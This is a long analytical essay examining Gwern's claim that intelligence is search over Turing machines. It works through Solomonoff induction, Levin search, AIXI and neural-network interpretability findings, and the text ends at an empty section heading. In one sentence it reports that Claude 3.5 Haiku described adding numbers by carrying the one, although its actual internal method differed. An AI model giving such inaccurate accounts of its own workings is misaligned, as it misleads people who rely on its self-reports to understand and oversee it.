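# Gwern's claim that intelligence is search over Turing machines

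## Establishing what Gwern said

Gwern Branwen, usually called Gwern, is a pseudonymous American writer whose website, Gwern.net, collects his long essays on artificial intelligence, statistics and many other subjects. He was one of the first to see that neural networks would keep getting more capable as developers made them bigger, and set out that view in a 2020 essay on the "scaling hypothesis". In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 13 November 2024, Gwern proposed that intelligence is nothing but search over Turing machines, and that more intelligence means more compute for that search. He explained the whole theory in three answers, which total under five hundred words and last about four minutes in an episode of more than an hour and a half.

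The conversation took place in person in August 2024, on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area. Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the copy he keeps on his own site, tells how it came about. He talked with Patel for several hours on one condition, that Patel publish only text. The two then prepared a transcript of more than 15,000 words, moving some questions around, cutting padding and adding links. Patel asked to make a video anyway. Voice actors, computer graphics and voice synthesis all failed to work out, so he re-enacted the interview with his friend Chris Painter speaking Gwern's words, and replaced Painter on screen with an avatar. (A fair number of people complained that the "AI voice" sounded robotic. It was Painter.)

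So we can't tell from the recording how Gwern sounded or how sure he was. In the text that Patel published, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern*, Gwern denies that there is any spot in the brain where a blow would eliminate fluid intelligence, and adds, "This doesn't exist." In the audio, going by a podcast app's machine transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern Branwen* (2024), Painter says only that he thinks "it'll turn out" that way, and he puts "I think" in front of several other claims too. Perhaps the edit cut hedges that Gwern had voiced, or perhaps Painter added new ones. The firmer wording is the one to judge, because Gwern has put his name to it twice, once with Patel and once on his own site.

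### The terms

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a simple mathematical model of a computer running one program. It has a tape marked off in squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines each move. Given enough tape and time, some Turing machine can carry out any calculation that any known computer can. The table of rules is in effect the program, so "Turing machine" and "program" are interchangeable here, and a longer Turing machine is a longer program.

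Searching over programs means considering many of them and keeping, or favouring, the ones that fit the data or solve the task. Given the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, a searcher might try "print the even numbers" and reject it at the first output, then try "print the squares" and keep it. The program "print 1, 4, 9, 16, then zeros forever" also survives, since it fits everything seen so far. Predicting speech or the weather would take far longer programs, and the number of possible programs doubles with each added binary digit of length. Search therefore needs a lot of compute, which is the amount of calculation available to a learner, whether chips or a brain supply it.

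A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually so that the network makes smaller errors on its examples. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Each setting of the parameters makes the network compute something different, so one can describe training as moving through a vast collection of programs. Gwern's use of "search" relies on that description, though he never spells it out in the interview.

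### The key sentence

Patel asked, "What is the grand parsimonious theory of intelligence going to look like?" He thought three trends pointed to a single explanation. The first is AI scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a network's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. The second is that brains scaled up from other primates to humans. The third is that the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, looks much the same throughout.

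Gwern replied that "all intelligence is is search over Turing machines". Both uses of "is" are correct. The sentence means "all that intelligence is, is search over Turing machines", with the same structure as "all he does is complain". "All" here means "the only thing", not "every". Gwern has since added the missing comma between the two uses of "is" on his own site.

Without the second "is", Gwern's sentence would become "all intelligence is search", which people would naturally read as "every intelligence searches". That is a much weaker claim, because every intelligent system might search while also needing something else, such as a built-in knack for the right kind of program. Gwern claims that intelligence is nothing more than search, so finding a second ingredient would prove him wrong, though the weaker claim could still be true.

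The rest of the passage supports the strong reading. Gwern uses the same construction for learning ("all we are doing"), the large brain and the large network. He also says he doesn't think "there's anything else other than that" to differences in intelligence. Patel, too, took him to mean "just search over Turing machines", and Gwern did not correct the paraphrase.

Gwern hedges the claim in two ways. He calls it the "10,000 foot view", and he says he *thinks* the success of scaling points to it. Because of the first hedge, he doesn't have to say how a brain represents programs or in what order it tries them, but he can't leave out a major ingredient, since even a high-level view should include it. With the second, he presents the claim as an inference from the fact that bigger networks worked, so it could in principle turn out to be wrong.

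That inference also depends on a link between neural networks and brains. Gwern makes this link later in the interview, when he refuses to believe in "two totally unrelated kinds of intelligence", one for humans, monkeys and guppies and another for computers. But when Patel asks for the biggest unresolved tension in his worldview, Gwern says he goes back and forth on whether human and neural network intelligence are two sides of the same coin. The theory requires both to be the same thing and nothing more, which is a much stronger claim than that they are not totally unrelated.

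### Six claims

The three answers contain at least six separate claims. They need numbers, because the evidence for one is often no evidence for its neighbour.

1. Turing machines can describe anything that happens. The subject is "anything", so this covers storms and chess games as much as minds, and it contains nothing specific to intelligence. It works as a premise: if some program reproduces every regularity in the world, then a learner who finds the right programs has nothing further to find.

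2. Learning and scaling are search over "more and longer Turing machines". Learning is what a brain or network does with its experience, and scaling is what engineers do when they build a bigger network and give it more data and compute. Gwern treats the two as one activity. He also mentions a further step, applying the machines "in each specific case".

3. There is no master algorithm, no single general procedure that would account for intelligence, only "a tremendous number of special cases" that we learn. Nor is there a "special intelligence fluid", by which he means a substance. (Fluid intelligence, the psychologists' term for the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, is something else, and Gwern accepts that it exists.) He explains fluid intelligence as recombination: the brain first learns many individual problems and then recombines what it has learned.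 How it does so he doesn't say. That is a sizeable gap, since recombining old solutions well, across any subject, sounds rather like a job for a master algorithm.

4. More intelligence is more compute for the search. Smarter people have more of it "to do search over more Turing machines for longer". "Longer" has changed its meaning since claim 2, where it described the length of the programs. Here it describes how long the search goes on.

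5. Small solutions to specific problems can come out of any large learned brain or network. Of networks Gwern says that "typically" one can "always" pull out a small model that does a specific task equally well, and the two adverbs leave it unclear whether he would tolerate exceptions. His reason is that the large model is only "a gigantic ensemble of small models", an ensemble being a group of models that work as one. He draws a conclusion about anatomy too: nobody will find an "IQ gland".

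6. General intelligence rarely evolves, because genes can hard-code small programs more cheaply. Patel had wondered why something so valuable took so long to appear. Gwern answers that an animal with the right program from birth beats one that has to run a "colossally expensive, unreliable, glitchy search process", which can need whole days to learn something. He expects general learning to lose out where the environment is static, where intelligence costs too much, or where the animal dies too young to profit.

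Someone could accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, they could accept claim 4, that more compute makes a mind smarter, but reject claim 3 because they think the compute does run a master algorithm. Patel leans toward this view because his smart friends seem to him to have more general "horsepower". Claim 5 could be false even if claim 2 is true, since a search might well end in one large program that nobody can take apart. Claim 6 is compatible with many theories of intelligence because it requires only that learning takes a lot of resources and genes take few.

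In claim 6, "intelligence" should mean the searching rather than the stock of programs that results, because Gwern contrasts intelligent animals with those whose genes wire their whole nervous system. Such animals have plenty of working programs but do no searching of their own. (Evolution did try out many variants on their behalf, and one could also call that search, but Gwern doesn't in this passage.) Elsewhere he is less strict about this distinction.

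### What Gwern added later

When Branwen put the interview on his own site, he kept the spoken words of this passage, changing only the punctuation, but added two notes in square brackets. The notes are undated, but the page mentions events of mid-2026, so he was still working on it then.

The first note follows claim 4 and concerns GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training neural networks. New GPUs are much faster than old ones, and people train far smarter networks on them. Gwern says that a new GPU only multiplies more numbers, faster. It has no master algorithm that the old one lacks, and no better way of multiplying two numbers. One could even move the finished network onto old GPUs, properly connected, and get exactly the same results after a wait.

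This illustrates claim 4 very well. The two chips differ only in how much they calculate per second, and the faster one produces a smarter network. By the same reasoning, the old chips could also have trained the smarter network, given enough memory and time, so what matters is the total amount of calculation, which fits "for longer".

Gwern also uses the example to argue against a master algorithm, but it doesn't support that conclusion. Both chips can run the same training procedure, and even if that procedure were a master algorithm, the comparison would come out just as he describes. Holding the algorithm fixed shows that compute can make a difference by itself, but not that the algorithm is unimportant or that there is no master algorithm.

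The note also has a smaller inconsistency. Gwern calls the trained network "smarter", but that network is what the search found, and it stays just as smart after the search has ended, even on a slow chip. In claim 6, intelligence was the search itself. The theory probably needs both senses, one for learning and one for what the learner can do afterwards, but Gwern uses one word for both.

In the second note, a single sentence that follows the line about the gigantic ensemble, Gwern writes that the continual success of ever smaller LLMs should now be less surprising. This fits the general idea of claim 5 better than its exact wording. Developers generally train a small language model separately, often on text generated by a larger model, rather than extracting it from the larger one. The result is also a generalist, whereas the small model in claim 5 is for "a specific task". Small LLMs do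 show that a lot of ability fits into few parameters, but they don't show whether a big network is a bundle of separable small ones.

### How the claim changes in retelling

Gwern's theory now circulates mostly in one-line versions, several of which are inaccurate. The machine transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode omits the second "is", so anyone quoting it quotes the weaker claim. Another directory's listing, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern* (2024), keeps both in its transcript, but its automatic summary reads "all intelligence is fundamentally a search over Turing machines". "Fundamentally" allows intelligence to involve other things as well, which Gwern's wording ruled out.

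Even the introduction on Gwern's own site condenses the view to "search over many small programs", whereas in the interview he spoke of "more and longer" ones. The small programs come from claim 5, which is about what one could extract from a large network afterwards, but the introduction treats them as part of the search itself. Someone who read only the introduction might conclude that scaling just finds more small programs, and miss that Gwern also expects it to find programs too long for a smaller learner to reach.

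Gwern's claim is most often shortened to "intelligence is search over Turing machines, and more intelligence is more compute". That is a fair summary of the exchange, but it combines two separate answers. His first answer, about what intelligence is, mentions scaling but not compute. He mentions compute only in his second answer, after Patel asks how the picture accounts for variation in human intelligence. Claim 4 therefore began as an explanation of why some people are smarter than others, and the worked example for artificial intelligence came only with the later note on GPUs. The short version also leaves out data and parameters. A few minutes later, recalling how he came to accept scaling, Gwern describes intelligence as perhaps just a lot of compute applied to a lot of data and a lot of parameters. The omission of data matters because a learner with endless compute and no data would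 have nothing to test its programs against.

The last and most tempting change is to equate Gwern's claim with a formal theory of search over programs. Two of the best known are Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every program consistent with the data, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, which adds planning for reward. Gwern names neither in the passage, but readers made the connection within weeks. In a comment under *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) glossed Gwern's proposal as "search over the space of Turing machines", i.e. AIXI. Gwern may well have had something similar in mind. But AIXI pursues rewards and has unlimited compute, while in the three answers Gwern mentions no rewards and explains differences in intelligence entirely by how much compute a mind has.

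## Stating the claim precisely: search over programs in theory

Gwern doesn't say how a search should choose between two programs that both fit the data, or how much computation the search takes. Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, worked out how to choose in the 1960s. The computer scientist Leonid Levin put an upper limit on the computation in 1973. Their results make the claim precise enough to calculate with, and the calculation rules out the simplest reading of "more compute".

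### Solomonoff induction

A universal Turing machine can run any program, as an ordinary computer can. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed to judge how probable a sequence is by the lengths of the programs that make such a machine print it. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^-L, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out. The rest vote on what comes next, each with its own weight. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes the total weight behind a sequence x as

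$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is the universal machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and U(p) = x* means that the output of p begins with x. To avoid counting the same program many times, the sum skips any program that would still print x without its last bit. The probability that the next digit is 0 is then M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. One repeats 01 forever, and the other prints those ten digits followed by endless 1s. Suppose also that the first is 5 bits long and the second is 14. The short program then has 2^9, or 512, times the weight of the long one, so the next digit is 0 with a probability of 512/513, about 0.998. Whichever digit appears rules out the program that didn't predict it. If it is a 1, the short program is eliminated despite its greater weight, and the predictor then expects only 1s.

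In the real theory, infinitely many programs are consistent with any finite amount of data. But each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest of these programs dominates the sum, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains.

Solomonoff also proved that this works. Let some computable rule μ generate the data, possibly with an element of chance, and let K be the length of the shortest program for μ. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the method gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. In the form given by Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, the expected total of these squares, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

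$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) \approx 0.35\,K(\mu)$$

For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total expected squared error is at most 347. Over a million digits, that is a typical error of less than two percentage points per prediction. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the method makes only finitely many mistakes if the source involves no chance. These guarantees are strong for a predictor that starts out knowing only that some program describes the source.

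Nobody can run it, because the sum can't be computed exactly. A program may have printed the first nine digits of the data correctly and still be running. It might print the tenth digit tomorrow, or never, and because of Turing's halting problem, no general procedure can determine which. One can only approximate the sum from below, by running more programs for longer, without knowing how much weight is still missing.

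Any real learner can therefore at best approximate the ideal predictor. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) proved that a predictor's total error stays bounded if its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from the ideal stays below a fixed limit. They also analyse a setting closer to neural network training, where the divergence may have no limit.

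The theory also requires a choice of U, and program lengths depend on that choice, just as the same instructions take up more room in some programming languages than in others. Suppose "print 0101010101, then 1s" takes 3 bits on a different machine, while "repeat 01" still takes 5. The odds are then 4 to 1 that the next digit is 1. The usual defence is that one machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a constant, which makes the choice unimportant in the long run. But the constant can be large, so the choice can still matter when a learner has little data.

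Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), treated this dependence as useful because a researcher who knows something about the problem can give short codes to the concepts that seem likely to help, which lowers K and therefore the error. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the advocates' hope for a universal prior with the "Bayesian establishment view", on which any justification of an inductive inference is conditional or relative. For Gwern's claim, the dependence means that two learners with equal compute and data could still differ in which programs are short for them, which would be a difference in intelligence that compute doesn't explain.

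### Levin search and the price of a bit

Levin search looks for a single program that solves the problem, instead of taking a vote among programs. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of L bits a share 2^-L of the total running time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a sequential version, which starts with a tiny time budget t and runs each program of L ≤ log₂ t bits for t × 2^-L steps. If none succeeds, it doubles t and starts again. The search has to check each answer because most programs produce useless output or never stop, so it suits problems where checking is quick. For example, to explain a sequence, it only has to compare the program's output with the data.

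If a program needs T steps and gets one step in every 2^L, the whole search takes about 2^L × T steps. Finding a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes roughly a billion steps, and finding a 40-bit program with the same running time takes about 10^15. In the toy example, Levin search would reach "repeat 01" about 512 times sooner than its rival, assuming they run equally fast, and would then stop.

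Gwern claims that more intelligence is more compute for the search. With C steps of compute, a blind search that runs each program for T steps can reach programs of up to about log₂(C/T) bits. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore adds only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), slightly more than one typed character at 8 bits each. Even 10^27 steps would take the search only to about 80 bits, or ten characters, for programs that run for 1,000 steps.

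Gwern spoke of "more and longer" Turing machines. With a thousand times the compute, a blind search can test about a thousand times as many programs, but they are only slightly longer. The search could instead use the extra compute for running time, and find programs that take a thousand times as many steps but have no more code than before.

Blind enumeration therefore can't explain what scaling has achieved. Ten extra bits could, with luck, reach a brilliant program that was just out of range once or twice, but progress would then come in rare jumps, whereas the scaling laws are smooth. If scaling is a search over programs, something must guide the search.

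### How much guidance is worth

Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, measured how much such help can save. He studied searches that learn about a candidate program only from its score, meaning how much of the target sequence it reproduces. The saving depends on how many parts of the program must change together before the score changes. In one family of problems, the searcher has to find a hidden string of binary choices. With 20 choices, the best strategy needs 11 tries on average if every correct choice raises the score by itself, but about 524,000 if the score stays flat until all 20 are right. The string contains the same amount of information in both cases.

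Silva also proved what he calls a conservation law. Each bit of structural knowledge built into a search removes at most one bit of searching, so it can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. The proof assumes, among other strong conditions, that only one program generates the target and that the score records only exact matches. In that worst case, ten bits of the right knowledge can help as much as a 1,024-fold (2^10) increase in compute. When the score gives partial credit, as in the 11-try problem, even a search with little built-in knowledge may need far less compute.

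One of Silva's test cases is the centre column of Rule 30, a simple grid of cells whose pattern looks random. A 74.5-bit program produces the column's first 500 terms, but Levin search would need around 10^25 steps to find it, even if the program printed a term at every step. Silva's engine, which works out part of a program's structure from the data before it tests anything, recovered a program for Rule 30. It succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences overall, but it finds only programs of the kinds it can build. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), every method that runs in a reasonable time will miss some short, fast programs.

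Engineers have made the same trade for years. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber made a method that had seen little practical use usable by giving short codes to a few powerful instructions suited to their problem. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, reports that a neural network trained to guess which functions a solution will contain made the search about ten times faster. That is a modest gain, a little over three bits in Silva's accounting, but the network was very simple.

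Guidance for the search can come from earlier solutions as well as from an engineer. Hutter mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's variants of Levin search that reuse subroutines from earlier, simpler problems. Suppose a 40-bit program consists of two 20-bit halves. A blind search takes 10^15 steps to find the whole program. But if two earlier problems each needed one half, the search could have found each half in about a billion steps and saved it under a short name. If joining the halves then takes 10 bits, finding the combination takes only another million steps. The total is about two billion steps, half a million times fewer than the blind search takes.

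This is probably the best case that the theory offers for Gwern's idea of recombination. Using compute on easy problems makes hard ones feasible. But this benefit depends on the data, which must present the right easy problems first, and on the algorithm, which must store and reuse what worked. More compute can fully explain the difference between two learners only if they share the same data and algorithm.

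### AIXI

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) uses sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing several moves ahead, for the planning in AIXI. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Another agent may well beat it in a particular environment. A bad choice of machine can also do more harm to an agent than to a predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging on the best actions. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it expected, but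 an agent that wrongly expects disaster behind a door may never open it to find out.

*From AGI to ASI* also discusses computable approximations of AIXI, which are still impractical. These approximations suggest that intelligence in this sense improves with more compute and data "given the right algorithms", a condition that Gwern's claim about compute leaves out.

### Where Gwern's sentence fits the theory

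Gwern's premise that Turing machines can describe anything that happens is close to the theory's starting point. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that computable processes include essentially any conceivable natural environment. But a program that describes data may not help predict what comes next. A program can describe a million coin tosses by containing them, which takes about a million bits, but it will be useless for predicting the next toss. Searching over programs is useful only because much of the world has descriptions far shorter than the data, and that doesn't follow from Gwern's premise.

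Solomonoff induction also weights all the programs that fit the data instead of selecting one, so it counts as "search" only if search can mean favouring some programs over others. This mixture differs from the "gigantic ensemble of small models" that Gwern sees in a large network, because each of Solomonoff's programs accounts for all the data, while each of Gwern's small models handles its own tiny problem.

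Whether the theory favours such a division of labour depends on the problems. Suppose 100 tasks each need a separate 50-bit program, for a total of 5,000 bits. If a shared procedure of 1,000 bits could handle them all with 10 extra bits per task, the total would be 2,000 bits, and Solomonoff induction would favour the shared procedure by 2^3,000 to 1. If the tasks have nothing in common, no such procedure exists and the theory favours the collection of special cases. So "a tremendous number of special cases" doesn't follow from search over programs alone. Gwern also has to assume that the world's problems share little that a learner can exploit.

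The theory prefers short programs only among those that fit the data, so it doesn't conflict with Gwern's "longer" ones. Solomonoff describes a system that has answered many questions about algebra and then gets questions about linguistics. A source that can answer both has a much longer description, and the predictor has to make new errors before it catches up. Broad experience therefore forces a learner towards longer programs.

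Compute doesn't appear in Solomonoff's error bound, because the ideal predictor has an unlimited amount. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that Solomonoff induction models prediction only at test time and can't describe training, which is most of what Gwern means by learning in a network. Compute is central to Levin search, but the bound on its search time doubles with each extra bit of program length. Gwern's claim requires a search with limited compute and a good guide to which programs to try, and neither theory supplies that guide.

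### The searcher and the programs it finds

Levin search is a short procedure that works on any problem whose answers can be checked. Its running time is within a constant factor of the fastest program's, but the constant is enormous: 2^L, where L is the length of that program in bits. Levin search sounds much like the master algorithm that Gwern says doesn't exist.

The natural reply is to distinguish the search procedure from the programs it finds. The procedure is simple and general, and all the knowledge of things like chess or grammar is in the specialized programs it finds. On this reading, Gwern denies only that any of these programs is a master algorithm. The interview gives this reading some support, since he mentions a "general purpose learning mechanism" that evolution rarely builds, so he evidently accepts that something general does the searching.

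The reply removes the contradiction but creates another problem. If intelligence is nothing but search, and one procedure does the searching, then that procedure accounts for intelligence. Gwern could answer that a loop of a few lines is too trivial to be called a "master algorithm". That's fair for Levin's loop, which is also hopeless in practice. But a practical searcher needs something to guide it, and it becomes harder to call the searcher trivial as the guide improves.

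The theory also doesn't guarantee that the programs found will be specialized. Levin search tries every program, including programs that learn and programs that search better than it does. If the problem is to do well on a thousand unfamiliar tasks, the solution that is easiest to find might be a general learner. "No master algorithm" is therefore a prediction that a successful search will find many separate solutions, and that no general procedure will account for most of the success.

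## Testing the claim on neural networks

Trained networks can be used to check whether a successful search ends in many separate solutions or in one general procedure. They also show what might guide such a search, since blind enumeration takes far too much computation. Gwern had sketched an answer four years before the interview in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do that.

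### Why a network stops memorising

In Gwern's explanation, a large network contains countless sub-models, his word for small solutions to specific problems. Many fit the training data only by accident. He argues that their errors average out, which leaves the network as a whole biased toward simple solutions.

But networks are also "lazy", in Gwern's word. Sub-models that memorise pieces of the data are the quickest to learn, and with little data they are also the smallest. He reckons that a network could store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method of addition would need. GPT-3's training text contains far more arithmetic than that, so a sub-model that memorised it all would become enormous, and other sub-models would displace it. Eventually, Gwern says, the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums "just is arithmetic".

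Models learn to reason late for a similar reason. Encoding English text without any knowledge of the language takes 8 bits per character. Using letter frequencies brings that down to about 5 bits, and using spelling brings it to 3 or 4. Getting Janelle's pronoun right ("she", not "he") saves less than 0.02 bits per character on average, because it rarely matters. Gwern puts human performance at around 0.7 bits per character and thinks that most of what we call intelligence lies in the last few tenths of a bit. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his 2022 follow-up, he adds that a model will memorise a huge number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile.

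Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, is the step after arithmetic in the 2020 account, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 interview. When the training text contains many slightly different tasks, learning each one separately is hard, so Gwern expects the network to find "more generic algorithms". In the interview, he spoke only of special cases. A generic learner is about the closest thing to a master algorithm that anyone could hope to find in a network, though he could call it one more special case.

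Gwern didn't trust this kind of argument at first. The case for pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict raw text, struck him as logically impeccable but also as a magic trick. Many algorithms are universal in theory but impractical. AIXI solves intelligence in theory, for example, and some of its relatives would need a computer bigger than the universe. Text prediction might have been impractical too, because there might not be enough text in the world, or the network might keep absorbing facts forever without learning to reason.

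GPT-3 changed his mind. He had expected the gains from scale to be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters, and they weren't. The curve that he quotes is

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is the compute spent on training. A thousand times the compute lowers the loss by about 28%. (Gwern also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in nats, which are larger units. In the same units the drop is about a quarter.)

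So measurements persuaded him, though the theory of universal algorithms had not. The curve is good evidence that extra compute improves prediction when the method stays the same, but it doesn't show whether the network improves by finding programs. Finding that out requires examining the network's internal computations.

### An algorithm forming inside a network

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues noticed that small networks trained on arithmetic tables could suddenly start to generalise long after memorising their examples. They called this grokking. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one such network.

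The network adds numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs, or roughly 30%. It soon got all of these right while doing no better than chance on the rest. Then, with no new data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly perfect within a few thousand training steps.

The network had found a method based on trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles of the two inputs, a and b, using the standard identities for sines and cosines. It then scores every possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

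$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for a few whole numbers k. For the right answer every term equals 1. For a wrong answer the terms are out of step and largely cancel. Nanda and colleagues located these pieces in the network's parameters and confirmed what they did by removing them.

Learning replaced a stored table with a program, which is about as direct as evidence for claim 2 gets, at least for a toy problem. The replacement was gradual, since the trigonometric method had been developing for some time before accuracy jumped, and training removed the memorised answers last. This helps explain why the search was feasible, because a half-built method seems to have been useful already, as in Silva's puzzles with partial credit.

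The experiment doesn't quite match Gwern's mechanism, though. He thinks memorising fails because the data eventually become too much to memorise, but here the amount of data stayed fixed, and the network could easily store all 3,800 sums. Memorising was at a disadvantage because the experimenters used weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking the parameters and so favours solutions that work with small ones. This built in a preference for something like compactness. Without weight decay, compute alone might have left the network with its memorised table of sums.

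### From one algorithm to a theory of deep learning

Many researchers at AI labs now suspect that deep learning in general is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. One example they can point to beyond toy arithmetic is InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, which Chris Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. A neuron that responds to dogs' heads takes its input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. In earlier layers, the same edge detectors help the network recognize faces, wheels and buildings.

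The number of parameters also provides indirect evidence. To approximate every smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, a method needs at least about ε^(-d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With 100 inputs, an error of 0.1 and r = 2, that is 10^50 parameters. Photographs have far more than 100 inputs, yet InceptionV1 classifies them with several million parameters. The functions that networks learn must therefore have some special structure. Programs are a good candidate because a network can imitate any reasonably small logic circuit without being vastly larger than the circuit. But the argument proves only that there is some structure, and another kind might explain the small number of parameters equally well.

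The claim's weak point is its description of training as search over programs, which fits the result better than the process. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a single network in small steps, without enumerating programs or comparing one whole program with another. Nobody has a good explanation of why this so often leads to compact algorithms when a network has plenty of room to memorise.

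Clean findings like Nanda's are also rare, and mostly come from networks that are small or unusually constrained. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that our tools may be inadequate. Neuroscientists who probed a video game console's processor one transistor at a time would also fail to find the games, even though the chip runs programs. That's a fair reply, but if a messy network doesn't count against claim 2, the evidence for it can come only from networks that people have managed to decipher, and those are not a random sample.

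### Are the programs special cases?

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks acquire skills in separate units, which they called quanta, and learn the most frequently used ones first. Suppose that the need for the k-th most common skill arises with a frequency proportional to k^-(α+1), where α is some positive number. A network that has learned the first n skills still fails wherever it needs one of the others, so its remaining loss is proportional to

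$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law, the same kind of curve as the scaling laws. Each skill can appear abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly, because there are many skills and most have little effect on the loss. That removes one difficulty for Gwern's claim, since a search that finds discrete programs can improve without visible jumps.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem made of many subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether a hidden selection of bits contained an odd number of 1s. It learned each subtask suddenly, but its average error across all subtasks fell smoothly. They then looked in language models for groups of predictions that pulled the parameters in similar directions, and found some that look like skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. They called the match with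 real scaling curves tentative.

The artificial problem was designed as a set of separate subtasks, so it's no surprise that the network learned separate skills. Language may not divide as neatly. Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't settle claim 3, which denies that there is a master algorithm, because a network could learn discrete skills and still get much of its ability from a few general ones. The skills a network learns first are the ones it needs most often, and a skill that is useful almost everywhere is a general one.

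Studies of arithmetic in language models give Gwern's claim more support. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the rough size of the answer. Another finds only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the model was asked how it did the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about other models in 2024, finding that arithmetic relied on a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and favour the answers that go with it.

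A bag of heuristics is "a tremendous number of special cases". It also counts against Gwern's earlier idea that the surviving sub-model "just is arithmetic", because these models were trained on an immense number of sums and still didn't converge on the general method. The toy network did, but it was trained on only one task, in a way that strongly favoured a compact solution.

But the special cases do share parts. Anthropic's researchers found that the features for adding last digits were also active on text that never mentions addition, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. The design of large models also suggests sharing. Many now use a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text through only some parts of the network. In 2022 Gwern doubted that dispatching work to separate sub-models was the right approach, and he later noted that the trend had gone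 towards many small experts combined with dense "cores". It's hard to see why a core would help if the network were just a collection of unrelated specialists.

### Getting a small model out of a large one

Claim 5 is that one can "always" pull a small model out of a large network and have it do a specific task equally well. The usual way to try this is distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output. It works well enough to be commercially useful. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running language models to distilling ever better frontier models into "mini" versions.

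A small model can also beat a much larger one on a single task. Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model with 770 million parameters beat one with 540 billion, about 700 times its size, at judging whether one statement follows from another. The small model was trained on labelled examples and reasons written by the large model, whereas the large model got only a few examples in its prompt. This made the comparison somewhat uneven, but Gwern's claim only requires that a small model can do the task.

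As with small LLMs in general, though, none of this shows that the small model was ever inside the large one. Pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network, is a better test of whether the network is a "gigantic ensemble of small models". Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh found in 2023 that they could delete at least half of a language model's 175 billion parameters without retraining it and with little loss of accuracy. A large network can therefore do without many of its parameters, but what remains is still a huge generalist, so this doesn't show that the network can be separated into small models. Where tasks share features, as they do in InceptionV1 and Claude, extracting the part that handles one task means also extracting much that serves the others.

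"Always" is surely too strong. Translating weather reports is a narrow task, and a small model could probably match a large one at it. Answering factual questions on any subject is also one task in a sense, but a model must store the facts, and a small one may not have room for them. Claim 5 holds only if "specific" already means something like "small enough to fit in a small model".

### How much of the progress is compute?

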